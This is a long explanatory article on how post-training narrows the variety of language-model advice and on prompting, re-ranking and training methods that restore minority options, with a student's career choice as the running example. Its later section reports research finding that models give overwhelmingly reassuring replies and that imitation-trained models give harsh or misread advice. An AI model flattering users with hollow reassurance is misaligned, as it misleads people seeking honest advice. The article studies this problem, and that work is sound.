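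The results were similar for 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state". Across 100 answers per question, the models covered 10% of the correct answers when asked for one at a time, 64% when asked for plain lists and 67% with Verbalized Sampling. The share of answers that were correct fell from 100% to 96% with either kind of list.

Larger models gained more variety from Verbalized Sampling than smaller ones did, and the smaller ones lost some quality. But prompting doesn't restore all the lost variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) found that replacing some of a model's layers with their versions from before post-training made the answers from Verbalized Sampling even more varied.

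### What do the stated probabilities mean?

Models seem to be better at describing a range of answers than at reproducing it when sampled repeatedly. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly how Americans would answer 100 opinion questions, and it misplaced 22% of the probability on average. When they had it answer as 100 different people and counted the results, it misplaced 46%. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that stated distributions also tended to match human behavior better than sampled ones on behavioral science tests. *CogGym* (2026) found the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the vast majority of psychology experiments.

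These tests compare the model's numbers with what people say or do. A student needs to know how likely each option is to suit her, so the probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that options given a 70% chance turn out to be right about 70% of the time. As Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?*, Zhang and colleagues instead checked whether the stated probabilities matched how often each answer appears in text. A model could pass that check and still mislead students, because what people recommend online may not suit them.

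The evidence on calibration is mixed. Jhang cites earlier studies in which models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, and in which asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers improved calibration on two sets of questions but worsened it on a third. In Jhang's own experiment, 15 model configurations estimated how likely a statement was before and after reading new information. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made extreme answers less common in all 15. However, the shift in the right direction ranged from 13.7 points smaller to 0.5 points larger than with a single estimate, though Jhang doesn't claim to know how far the estimates should have moved. A student who mentions that she repairs engines might find that the probabilities change less when she has asked for a weighted list.

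In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated probabilities help with decisions. Two models had to find their way through a maze, each seeing different parts of it. Exchanging probabilities often worked no better than naming a move. Performance consistently improved when the researchers corrected the probabilities using data on which moves had been right. An advice service could make a similar correction only if it learned how its recommendations had turned out, which might take years for a career choice.

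### The method applied to one request

Suppose the student writes, "I'm 18 and have good marks in mathematics. Give me five different kinds of things I could do after school, and estimate what percentage of people like me each would suit best." This request specifies what the percentages should measure, which the phrase "with their probabilities" doesn't do. The table shows an invented reply and the numbers from 1 to 100 that would select each option in a random draw.

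| Option | Stated percentage | Numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 45% | 1–45 |
| Mechanical engineering | 25% | 46–70 |
| Economics | 15% | 71–85 |
| Statistics | 10% | 86–95 |
| Apprenticeship with an electrician | 5% | 96–100 |

If a thousand students sent this request and the software showed each of them one option drawn at random, about 50 would see the apprenticeship, compared with one using the collapsed model. But those 50 would be chosen at random, so 95% of the students it suits would still miss it. A random draw makes sense for stories, where variety across users is part of the aim, but for advice it's usually better to show everyone the whole list. The student can then say what she likes and dislikes about the five options and ask the model to revise the list.

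Zhang and colleagues didn't test personal advice. Their main tests covered creative writing, simulated conversations, factual questions and writing practice math problems. Their results don't show that a list would include the best option for a particular person, that its percentages would be accurate or that people would choose better after reading it. The list might also contain five computing degrees, even if the user asks for "different kinds of things".

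### Avoiding the obvious answer

Asking a model for a less obvious answer can replace one default with another. In *When every AI model gives the same advice*, Neely (2026) describes an experiment by Cody Collier, who put everyday questions to 65 models and recorded 127,918 answers. When asked what to study, the models answered computer science 90% of the time. When told to avoid the obvious answer, they all gave the same second answer. This is one person's experiment, though Neely reports that an independent recount of the data found the same pattern with slightly different figures.

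Jang and colleagues saw the same thing with numbers. When they asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

If a student rules out computer science and the collapsed model from the earlier examples rescales its other answers, mechanical engineering rises from 2% to 67%, but the apprenticeship rises from 0.1% to only 3.3%. She would do better to say what is wrong with the obvious answer, because "nothing that keeps me at a desk" counts against economics as well as computer science. According to Neely, Collier likewise found that specific details about the user's situation changed the answer.

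Collier's other remedy was to choose with a random number. Someone looking for a book could ask for 20 titles and use a random number generator to pick one, which gives each title a 5% chance. The number has to come from outside the model because a model's own picks can be heavily skewed. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of calls, and it chose heads in 85% of coin flips.

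A random draw gives each bad suggestion on the list the same chance as each good one. A bad book may waste an evening, but it would be reckless to choose what to do about savings or a marriage this way. It would still be reasonable to use a draw to choose which unfamiliar option to read about first.

### Consulting several models

A second model helps little if it has the same default answer, as competing models often do. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of a second model, using 18 open models and 1,000 real requests that had many possible answers. For each request, they collected 50 answers, removed duplicates and added up the quality scores of the rest. They then divided the total by the highest possible score for 50 different answers.

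On the requests kept for testing, the best single model scored 23.8%, and taking half the answers from each of the two best models gave the same score. Choosing the best model for each request with hindsight would have raised the score to 33.0%. A program trained to predict the best model from the request reached 26.3%, so a product with access to many models could recover some of the difference. An ordinary user without such a program would have to guess which model to use.

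The choice of prompt mattered more than the second model. The best model scored 18.5% when asked for one answer per request and 23.8% when asked for a full list. But these scores depend on how a reward model rates quality, so they may undervalue good but unusual suggestions.

### Getting the model to ask

Another way to use several models is to treat disagreement among them as a sign that the user should say more. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a system that collects answers from different models, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. High entropy suggests that the request is unclear and the system should ask a question. This method could fail on the requests where default collapse is worst. If every model recommends computer science, the entropy is zero and the system won't ask, although the student has said almost nothing about herself.

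*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognize an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but seldom ask for clarification before answering one. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

Stored facts about the user can have the same effect. Litvak and Leqi gave five models a short summary of the person seeking advice, and all five raised fewer relevant unknowns than they had without it. They also made up facts in 3.7% to 11.7% of replies, up from at most 1%. Adding the checklist of things a model might not know increased Claude Sonnet 4's average from 2.18 unknowns per reply to 4.24 and reduced invented facts in all five models.

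The checklist also made the advice safer. Without stored facts, it reduced harmful advice from 19.0% to 3.7% of replies for Llama 3.3, but only from 14.3% to 10.3% for Qwen3. The full effect required both the named categories, such as health and dependents, and the label "unknown" beside each one.

A general instruction to ask questions may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. They therefore trained models with two rewards. One depends on whether the model asks when a request is ambiguous and answers when it is clear. The other measures how much the user's reply helps:

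gain = ln p(right answer | request and reply) − ln p(right answer | request).

In the earlier example, learning that the student hates classrooms and repairs engines raised the chance that an apprenticeship suits her best from 10% to 53%. If the apprenticeship was right for her, a question that brought out those facts would score ln(0.53/0.10), or about 1.67. A question whose answer did not change that chance would score zero.

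This reward requires examples with known right answers, which are scarce for careers and relationships. *When and What to Ask* (2026) has the same limitation because it builds its conversations from questions that already have answers. In that paper, training the model against a list of points it needed to clarify improved both its questions and its final answers.

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested longer conversations with simulated users, some of whom were vague, contradicted themselves or refused to answer. Most models were more than 70% accurate overall, but they tended to ask too few questions as the conversation went on, especially the smaller models. A student who first mentions in her fifth message that she dislikes desks may therefore get fewer follow-up questions than if she had said so at the start.

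Users can tell the model to ask them questions, for example, "Before recommending anything, ask me up to three questions whose answers could change your recommendation." This applies the rule from decision theory described earlier, although a model with an exaggerated default may still misjudge which answers would matter.

### Re-ranking a list for variety

Once a system has a pool of options, it can choose a short, varied list from them. A common method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998 for search results and summaries. It builds the list one item at a time, always adding the option d with the highest value of

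λ × relevance(d) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity between d and any option already on the list).

The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the method ranks by relevance alone, and lower values penalize repetition more.

Suppose the pool contains computer science with a relevance of 0.90, software engineering with 0.85 and an apprenticeship with 0.60. The two degrees have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the apprenticeship has a similarity of 0.2 to each degree. The list starts empty, so computer science comes first because it has the highest relevance. The table shows the scores for second place.

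| Candidate for second place | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.675 | −0.025 |
| Apprenticeship | 0.520 | 0.200 |

With λ at 0.9, the student sees two computing degrees first, but with λ below about 0.74, the apprenticeship comes second. The result depends heavily on where the relevance scores come from. If they are the collapsed model's own probabilities, the apprenticeship starts with almost no relevance, and λ would have to be very low to bring it back. A value that low would also bring back options that are merely odd.

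PoolDPP, the method in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, scores whole sets of options instead of adding one option at a time. The score for two options with similarity s is the product of their quality scores times 1 − s². If relevance is the quality score, the two computing degrees score 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.19, or 0.15, while computer science and the apprenticeship score 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.96, or 0.52. One version picks a high-scoring set, and another draws sets at random in proportion to their scores.

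Re-ranking can't add an option that the pool lacks. On the ambiguous database requests, the pools contained at most 42% of the valid interpretations on average, and PoolDPP's short lists included about half of those. If a collapsed model suggests the apprenticeship in 0.1% of replies, a pool of 200 separate replies has only an 18% chance of including it. A designer would do better to ask the model for varied lists, pool them, and then re-rank the results.

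More variety also doesn't guarantee more right answers. On school mathematics problems, PoolDPP made the solutions more varied, but at least one of ten solutions was correct for 91.5% of problems, compared with 92.5% for the best ordinary sampling.

### What longer lists and more questions cost

Long lists take time to read, and Liu and colleagues found that answer quality fell as a list went on. They also found that models gave better answers on average when asked for only one. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), people who worked with language models often sampled five to ten outputs to get a sense of the range, but many found comparing them overwhelming. Someone deciding whether to leave a partner is unlikely to read 20 options carefully. Three options that really differ, each with a sentence on whom it would suit, may be more useful.

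Asking users questions first delays the advice. When Claude Sonnet 4 had stored facts about the user, the checklist lowered the rated usefulness of its first reply from 3.72 to 3.57 on a five-point scale. After the model received answers to its questions, its reply was rated 3.67 with the checklist and 3.61 without, a small benefit that users miss if they leave before answering. Questions about health, money and family also collect sensitive information, and Litvak and Leqi recommend getting explicit consent.

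Specific questions are easier to answer than open-ended requests to explain oneself. Even a student who has never considered an apprenticeship can say in a few seconds whether she would rather work with her hands.

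## Which training methods keep minority options available?

Prompts and re-ranking work with the probabilities a model learned in training. Developers have also tried changing the training itself by altering the KL penalty, the pairs of answers the model trains on, the distribution it learns to match, and the reward. Most of these changes make answers more varied, but few help the model identify who should get an unusual answer.

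Test scores can hide this difference. In the earlier example, an apprenticeship would suit 100 of every 1,000 students best, and 95 students would say, if asked, that they hate classrooms and like repairing things. A model that recommends an apprenticeship to 95 students at random will reach nine or ten of the 100 students whom an apprenticeship suits best. A model that recommends it to the 95 who hate classrooms will reach 50 of them. Both models recommend apprenticeships equally often, so they would score the same on a measure of variety.

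### Splitting the penalty

Soft Preference Learning, the remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives separate weights to the KL penalty's two effects, variety and closeness to the reference model. If γ is the weight on variety and β the weight on closeness, training maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − γ Σ π(y) ln π(y) + β Σ π(y) ln π₀(y).

(Slocum and colleagues write α for γ, but α stood for typicality bias above.) The same proof as before gives the solution

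π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/γ) × exp(r(y)/γ).

When γ equals β, this is ordinary preference tuning. The table shows how often the model would recommend computer science if 60% of raters preferred it to an apprenticeship and β stayed at 0.1.

| Weight on variety (γ) | Both equally likely before tuning | Computer science ten times as likely before tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary tuning) | 98.3% | 99.8% |
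| 0.2 | 88.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| 1 | 60% | 65.4% |

At γ = 1, the model's answers match the raters' split if both options start out equally likely. A larger γ also helps options that supervised fine-tuning has made rare. Ordinary tuning leaves a ten-to-one ratio between equally good answers unchanged, while tuning with γ = 1 shrinks the ratio to about 1.26 to one.

The formula is equivalent to sampling whole answers from the ordinary tuned model at a temperature of γ/β. Normal sampling software can't do this because it works token by token. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, and compared 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of quality with three of variety. Their method offered a better trade-off than DPO with a higher token temperature in all nine pairings, and in six it also beat DPO with the other sampling rules they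 tried.

Quality still fell as variety rose, and the method worked best with γ between β and 1, so exact proportionality wasn't the best setting in practice. One reason is that the variety term doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Suppose two replies both recommend an apprenticeship, but one is careless, and 80% of raters prefer the other. Ordinary tuning with β = 0.1 would produce the careless reply about one time in a million, while tuning with γ = 1 would produce it 20% of the time.

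On mathematics problems, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium questions. Soft Preference Learning did best on hard ones when the model had many attempts, beating DPO by 10% on hard school problems after 128 attempts. Someone choosing a career can't try 128 options the way they could check 128 answers to a mathematics problem.

Proportional answers can make advice worse once a user has described her situation. Suppose raters' preferences matched what suits students who mention classrooms and engines. A model with ordinary tuning would almost always recommend the apprenticeship to these students and be right about 53% of the time, while a model that recommended options in proportion to those preferences would be right only 40% of the time. Soft Preference Learning protects the minority option when the model has no information about the student, but it also keeps the model recommending less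 suitable options after the student has shared a good deal.

### Choosing which answers to reward

Instead of changing the penalty, developers can change the pairs of answers used in DPO. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, select pairs in four steps:

1. The model writes a pool of replies to one prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Replies with scores near the top of the range become candidates for the preferred answer, and those near the bottom become candidates for the rejected one. A threshold ρ sets how far each group extends, as a percentage of the range.
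3. The method picks the rarest reply from the top group and the most common reply from the bottom group.
4. Ordinary DPO then trains the model to favor the first over the second.

Suppose the pool for the student's question contains these replies, with invented scores.

| Reply | Reward | How common in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, well argued | 10 | Common |
| Apprenticeship, well argued | 8 | Rare |
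| Computer science, badly argued | 2 | Common |
| Lottery tickets | 0 | Rare |

When ρ is zero, the method works like ordinary DPO and trains the model to prefer the well-argued case for computer science to the lottery tickets. When ρ is 30%, the top group covers scores from 7 to 10 and the bottom group covers scores from 0 to 3, so the model learns to prefer the apprenticeship to the badly argued case for computer science.

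The method can select the apprenticeship only if it appears in the pool and meets the score threshold. It is unlikely to appear if the model has already collapsed. If the reward model gave it a 6 because most raters found it odd, the method would never select it. The threshold keeps out bad ideas, but it relies on the same majority judgments that made the option rare.

Lanchantin and colleagues first tested the method on random descriptions of people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The original Llama-3.1-8B model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. With the best version of their method, the number of different values for each attribute averaged 54.1% of the number of valid replies, compared with 8.5% for DPO. The paper's headline figure of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points, and the method's result was more than six times DPO's. But every correctly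 formatted reply received the same reward, so this task couldn't show whether the method separates good rare answers from bad ones.

The other headline figure, a 74.6% increase in story diversity, comes from lists of five keywords for stories. Those lists were rated 6.4% lower in quality than DPO's. When the original Llama model turned the keywords into full stories, the same setting produced only 15% more distinct words than DPO, with a 2% lower quality score. The diversity gain was much smaller when the model wrote at length, as it does when giving advice.

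Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep all the pairs but give more weight to those with unusual winners. They measure each answer's average distance from the other answers to the same prompt, then adjust these distances so that the smallest is zero and the total equals the number of answers. They multiply each pair's DPO loss by the winner's adjusted distance.

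This weighting can have extreme effects when a prompt has few answers. If three of four replies recommend computer science in equally typical ways and one recommends an apprenticeship, the three each get a weight of zero and the apprenticeship gets a weight of four. The model then learns nothing from pairs in which a computer science reply is preferred. In the experiments, quality fell when prompts had at most four answers each. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but lost some of the added variety.

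Chung and colleagues trained small Llama and Mistral models on stories from a Reddit forum where many people answer the same writing prompt. They used upvotes to decide which stories the models should prefer, and gave unusual stories more weight. Five of the researchers then compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them. They judged the Llama model's set more varied than GPT-4o's every time, and said it had the best story in 68% of comparisons, against 24% for GPT-4o. When compared with a model trained on the same stories using ordinary DPO, which lacks the extra weighting, their model won on variety by 62% to 26%, with no significant difference in quality. The judges agreed poorly about variety in that comparison. Much of the advantage over GPT-4o therefore probably came from training on many people's stories rather than from the weighting.

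Neither method accounts for who is asking. An unusual answer that wins gets more weight whether or not it suits the user, and one that loses gets no help. The results also depend on how the difference between answers is measured. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop abstract, reports that stories still converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening after training designed to preserve diversity. Earlier evaluations had missed this because they measured words and embeddings. Advice could go wrong in the same way if a model learned many unusual arguments for the same recommendation, such as computer science.

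A newer method, described in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), trains a model for both quality and variety of meaning. It scores sets of answers using determinantal point processes, which PoolDPP also uses to produce its short lists. Unlike re-ranking, this training changes the model's own probabilities. But a score for a set of answers still can't identify which answer suits which person unless the quality score depends on facts about that person.

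### Learning from many answers to the same question

Spectrum Tuning, a method from Sorensen and colleagues, trains a base model on more than 90 tasks that have many valid answers, such as survey questions, poems and draws from a random distribution. Each training example describes the task and then lists a series of answers in random order. Only the answers count toward the loss, and training makes one pass through the data.

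The series teaches the model two skills. Before the first answer, the model has only the description, so it lowers its loss by spreading probability over all plausible answers. Before later answers, it also has the earlier ones in context. If they all came from the same person, it can lower its loss by inferring what that person is like. Advice needs this second skill, which the other methods described so far don't teach directly.

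Sorensen and colleagues trained a version on only the first answer, to separate learning to spread answers from learning to use examples. Given just a description, it produced 37.9 distinct valid answers in 100 attempts, about the same as the full method's 36.7. Given three examples and no description, it produced 33.0, compared with 42.1 for the full method. So training a model to spread its answers isn't enough to teach it to use examples well.

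The models gave much more varied answers than ordinary instruction-tuned models. On 22 tasks with answers that software could check, the Gemma version gave 40.5 distinct valid answers per 100 when given only a description, compared with 6.2 for Google's own tuned version. For Llama, the figures were 37.4 and 24.0.

The evidence that the method fits answers to individuals is weaker. On the World Values Survey task described earlier, Gemma's loss was 1.36 after Spectrum Tuning, so it typically gave a person's real answer a probability of about 26%, compared with 22% for the base model. But Gemma's best guess was right 42.6% of the time, barely above the base model's 42.1%. Across 15 comparisons on multiple-choice tasks, accuracy matched the base model's in ten, improved in three and fell in two. The method mostly avoids the damage that ordinary post-training causes, but it adds little to the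 base model's ability to pick the right answer for someone.

One of the tests, on choosing flights, resembles giving a recommendation. On that test, Spectrum Tuning lowered the loss for all three model families, which means they assigned better probabilities. But accuracy didn't rise for any of them, and it fell from 42.0% to 33.4% for Llama.

The resulting models also aren't ready to give advice. They generally do worse than ordinary assistants on standard tests of ability, and they often ignore instructions such as a five-word limit. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving one excellent reply and covering a whole distribution may conflict so much that developers need a separate model for each, perhaps combining them when answering. For advice, the model that covers the distribution could propose options, and a conventional assistant could discuss them with the user. Developers would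 also need a new kind of training data that lists facts about one person, followed by the option that turned out to suit them.

### Holding the mix near a target

Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify how often each perspective should appear. Their objective adds a second penalty to the one for ordinary RLHF. If q is the target mix and κ is the weight on matching it, training maximizes

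average reward − β × KL(model from reference) − κ × KL(mix of perspectives from q).

(The paper uses the inverses of both weights.) In the solution, each perspective's share is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(β/(β+κ)) × (target share)^(κ/(β+κ)).

In the 60–40 example with β = 0.1 and a target of 60%, a κ of 0.1 lowers computer science's share from 98.3% to 90.3%, and a κ of 0.9 lowers it to 68.4%.

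The solution changes only how often each perspective appears. Replies within a perspective keep the relative probabilities that ordinary RLHF would give them. In the earlier example of two replies that both recommend an apprenticeship, the careless one would still make up about one in a million apprenticeship replies, however often the model recommended apprenticeships. This is a clear advantage over Soft Preference Learning, which can't bring back an uncommon recommendation without also bringing back bad ways of making it.

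Dierking and colleagues use a method called stance-distribution matching. One AI judge decides whether a prompt involves the chosen value, and another places several replies on a scale between the value's two sides. The training program then compares the mix of stances across all relevant prompts with the target.

Pooling the prompts matters a lot for advice. If every prompt had its own target of 10% apprenticeships, the model would have to recommend one to 10% of students who say they hate manual work. With a pooled target, it could instead concentrate those recommendations on students who like repairing engines. This would also earn the highest reward if the reward model scored apprenticeships higher for the students they suit. But the target penalty doesn't require this matching, so with a poor reward model, random recommendations could satisfy the target just as well.

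The method has had a preliminary test, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two settings. In each, the researchers rewarded one side of one cultural value and set a target mix for a different value. The model came to favor the rewarded side, while its mix on the other value moved closer to the target. The test didn't cover cases where the reward and the target conflict over the same value, as they usually would when raters prefer one career and the target protects another. Judging errors are another risk, because training could push the model toward replies that judges mistake for the minority view.

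### Rewards for more than one group

Changing the reward addresses an earlier cause of the problem, which is that training averages the preferences of raters who want different things. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show that a single reward model fits an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much feedback each group gives. They prove a lower bound on the resulting error for each group, which rises with the distinctiveness of the group's preferences and is proportional to one minus its share of the feedback. If two equally distinctive groups give 20% and 80% of the feedback, the bound is four times as high for the smaller group.

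The method first sorts raters into groups by expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating which group each rater belongs to and refitting a reward model for each group. It then trains one assistant to maximize whichever group's reward is lowest, minus the usual KL penalty.

In one demonstration of the problem, a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews but ignored length. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method served both groups better than existing methods. But a short, positive review can easily satisfy both groups, while a student has to choose between studying computer science full time and training as an electrician.

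In the earlier example about paying for college, scholarships were worth 3 to high-income students and 1 to low-income students, while the Pell Grant was worth 1 and 20, respectively. If the prompts don't mention income and we ignore the KL penalty, the strategy that maximizes the benefit to whichever group benefits less is to recommend scholarships 90.5% of the time and the Pell Grant 9.5% of the time. Each group then gets an average benefit of 2.81. The method brings back the Pell Grant, but at random, so nine in ten low-income students still don't hear about it. Always recommending the Pell Grant would give a higher average benefit across all students, 4.8. If the assistant asked about income, high-income students could get 3 and low-income students 20.

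This example also assumes that the rewards measure benefit on a common scale, which comparisons don't provide. Adding 10 to all of a group's Bradley–Terry rewards leaves every predicted choice unchanged, but it could change which group appears worst off. Developers therefore have to choose a common scale, and that choice can determine which group the assistant serves.

*MPO* (2025) also points to practical problems, namely unstable training and the resources needed to fit several reward models. *APPA* (2026), a successor to MaxMin-RLHF, criticizes it for updating the assistant for only the worst-off group at each step and discarding what the other groups contribute. *APPA* instead gives every group a weight and adjusts the weights throughout training to try to improve both the average and the worst result. It also lets groups keep their data on their own systems. This seems a better way to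 train a shared assistant, but the assistant still needs some information from the user to know which group's answer to give.

Other methods supply that information. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes PAL, which learns personalized reward models, and FSPO, which trains an assistant to adapt to a user from a few of that user's preferences. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) distinguishes these methods, which need information about raters, from methods that predict a range of rewards for an answer. Predicting a range can show that raters disagree about the apprenticeship, which might be a good reason to mention it or ask a question, but not which students would benefit from it.

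Personalized rewards come closest to fitting the answer to the person, but they still learn what that person prefers to read. A student who has always preferred replies about university could receive more of them, even if an apprenticeship would suit her better. Group rewards could also treat her as a typical member of her group, as some models did when given only a demographic profile.

### Who decides which minority options to protect?

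Every method contains someone's decision about which uncommon answers deserve protection, even when the developer never writes down a target.

| Method | What decides how common an option becomes | What could direct it to the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Preference Learning | Raters' preferences and the weight on variety | Raters who take account of facts in the prompt |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | The reward threshold and the measure of rarity | A reward model that takes account of those facts |
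| Weighting by unusualness | Which answers win, and their distance from the rest | Winners chosen with those facts in mind |
| Spectrum Tuning | The answers in the training data | Earlier answers from the same person |
| Stance-distribution matching | A target set by the developer | A good reward model and a pooled target |
| MaxMin-RLHF and *APPA* | The choice of groups and the scale of their rewards | Information about the user's group |

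For matters of opinion, the distribution of views in a population is a natural target for a model. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a survey on reducing income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the rest divide among three other policies. A model that presents these views in proportion would describe the public fairly. But a patient who asks how to treat cancer shouldn't have a 10% chance of being recommended an unproven remedy because 10% of raters believe in it.

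For advice, a developer could base the target on what raters prefer, what people currently do or what would suit the people asking. In the student's case, apprenticeships might make up 40%, 5% or 10% of the target, respectively. Only the last is about whether the advice is good, and it's the hardest to measure. Surveying people some years after their choice would help, but students who now take apprenticeships despite good marks may differ from those who would take one if more advisers suggested it.

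A target also needs a list of acceptable options. Reward thresholds test whether an answer is popular enough and distance measures test whether it's different, but none of the methods tests whether an option is permissible, feasible and best for people who can be identified in advance. Experts could rule out unsafe or illegal options, while people who have taken an unusual route could explain why it worked for them and what they gave up.

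Disagreement with the majority is a poor guide to whether a view is legitimate. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), which trains reward models for particular countries, removes comparisons on which a country's raters agree with a global reward model, since these add little about the country's own views. It also gives less weight to the largest disagreements, because they could make the model overly biased. This is a sensible precaution against careless or extreme ratings. But when a common recommendation is badly wrong for a small group, that group's ratings should disagree with it strongly, and giving them less weight could weaken the evidence for the options that matter most to the group.

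Developers could reduce the stakes by setting targets for what a model mentions rather than what it recommends. For instance, they might require the model to include an apprenticeship in at least half of the lists it gives to students who have said nothing about themselves, and drop the requirement once a student has said what she wants. Many students would read one extra line, but the model wouldn't have to recommend an apprenticeship to anyone unsuited to one.

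## Is more varied advice better advice?

More variety improves advice only if the added replies are good and reach the people they suit. Kumar and colleagues, who compared models with human advisers on Reddit, measured variety and quality separately. They found it easy to make a model's advice more varied, but much harder to do so without lowering its quality.

### Five kinds of reply

The researchers had a language model score each reply on two scales. The first, hedonic impact, runs from −1 (hard to hear) to +1 (soothing). The second, agency and reality orientation, runs from −2 to +2. Replies score above zero on it if they help people see their situation clearly and make their own choice, and zero if they only give practical help. They score below zero if they distort the facts, offer hollow reassurance or simply give orders.

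Each reply falls into one of five types, based on its two scores. The table gives an invented reply of each type to a student who skipped most of her first-year computing classes, failed the exams and blames the lecturers.

| Type | How it feels | Agency and reality | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healer | Warm or neutral | Positive | "That's a hard result. If you still care about computing, the resits are a second chance." |
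| Stoic | Hard to hear | Positive | "You skipped most of the classes. If you want this degree, face that and take the resits." |
| Technician | Neutral | Zero | "Register for the August resits by 30 June." |
| Enabler | Usually warm | Zero or negative | "None of this is your fault, and you'll sail through the resits." |
| Doomer | Hard to hear | Zero or negative | "You're lazy. Take the resits, but you'll probably fail those too." |

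The names sound harsher than the rules that define them. A friendly reply that contains only practical steps counts as an Enabler, and a blunt one counts as a Doomer, though neither is necessarily harmful.

### How reassuring are the models?

The 1,280 posts came from 13 Reddit forums on subjects such as debt, depression and infidelity. The human reply was the top-rated comment on each post. When GPT-5.4-nano judged the replies, Healers (supportive replies) made up 46.2% of the human replies, 91.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's, 95.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 99.8% of GPT-5.1's. The effective number of reply types was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models.

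People also varied their approach by subject. On the domestic violence forum, 26% of human replies were something other than a Healer, compared with 93% of replies to posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. Gemini, the most varied of the three models, did not exceed 26% in any context.

However, much of the variety in the human replies isn't worth copying. Enablers made up 20.2% of them and Doomers 20.9%, while only 7.6% were Stoics and 5.1% Technicians. So about three quarters of the human replies that weren't Healers were Enablers or Doomers, the two failed types. If we count every Enabler as a Healer and every Doomer as a Stoic, the effective number for people falls to 2.2, which is still higher than the models' 1.0 to 1.2 but much closer to it.

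The size of the gap between human and model replies also depends on which model judges them. Gemma-4-31B classed 13.8% of the human replies as Healers, compared with 55.4% to 78.8% of the models' replies. With Qwen3.5-27B as judge, the figures were 14.5% and 65.4% to 92.0%. The models' replies were almost uniform only when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge. Its agency scores exactly matched one researcher's labels in just 46.8% of a set of test replies.

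The Olmo 3 checkpoints lost much of their variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and became more reassuring at the same stage. On 1,652 test situations, Healers rose from 26.9% of replies for the base model to 70.2% after SFT and 78.2% after DPO, then fell to 74.0% for the final Instruct model.

But the base model was no better an adviser than the finished model. Only 0.8% of its replies were of the Stoic type, compared with 1.4% of the finished model's and 12.0% of people's. Both models matched the human choice of reply type at about the same rate, barely above chance. Training mostly replaced enabling and practical replies with reassuring ones. It can't have removed much constructive challenge, because the base model offered hardly any.

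### Copying human replies

The simplest fix is to train a model on what people wrote. Kumar and colleagues did this with the finished Olmo model, using 6,610 situations from Reddit, Stack Exchange, a counselling site and a careers site. They trained one version on the human replies alone and two others to write a short plan or a rationale before the reply. The effective number of types rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for humans.

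By that measure, the repair had worked. But in the 199 situations where the human reply was a Stoic, 57% to 68% of the imitation models' replies were Doomers. One husband asked whether he was wrong to take fatty food away from his wife, whose gallbladder had been removed. One imitation model told him he was wrong and should work on his attitude. Another told him he didn't know her medical history, although he had just described it.

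The researchers then asked 178 Americans who said they had experience of giving advice to compare unlabelled replies. They ranked each imitation model above the ordinary one only about a quarter of the time, both for what the person would want to hear now and for what would help in the longer term. They also rated the imitation models' advice more than a point higher for potential harm on a seven-point scale. The researchers had predicted, in a plan registered beforehand, that imitation would improve the advice.

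This result doesn't show that the raters disliked challenge, because they may have been rejecting careless replies. Copying human text damaged the model in other ways. The version trained on replies alone lost 18 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, and the model judges found that the imitation models seriously misread 31% to 42% of a sample of posts.

The human replies were a poor standard because upvotes can reward wit or cruelty as well as wisdom. On 64 test posts by people who seemed to be at risk, Gemma classified 19% of the human replies as potentially harmful, compared with 3% of the ordinary model's replies.

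### Teaching the approach, then the quality

Kumar and colleagues compared 13 training recipes in all, which fall into four groups:

- Three recipes copy human replies, as described above.
- Five train on replies that the Olmo model wrote itself. For each situation, it wrote three replies in the ordinary way and three with a private note about what the person needed, which GPT-5.4 had reconstructed from the human reply. The researchers selected replies at random, by quality or by how closely their approach matched the human one, and then used SFT or DPO.
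- Three use reinforcement learning. The model writes eight new replies to each situation, and training favours those that score best, either for approach or for quality.
- Two combine the methods, teaching the approach from selected replies and then using reinforcement learning to improve quality.

In every group except the first, the human reply could influence the approach, but the model wrote the text. Gemma scored quality by rating tone, understanding, honesty, potential harm and padding, without seeing the human reply.

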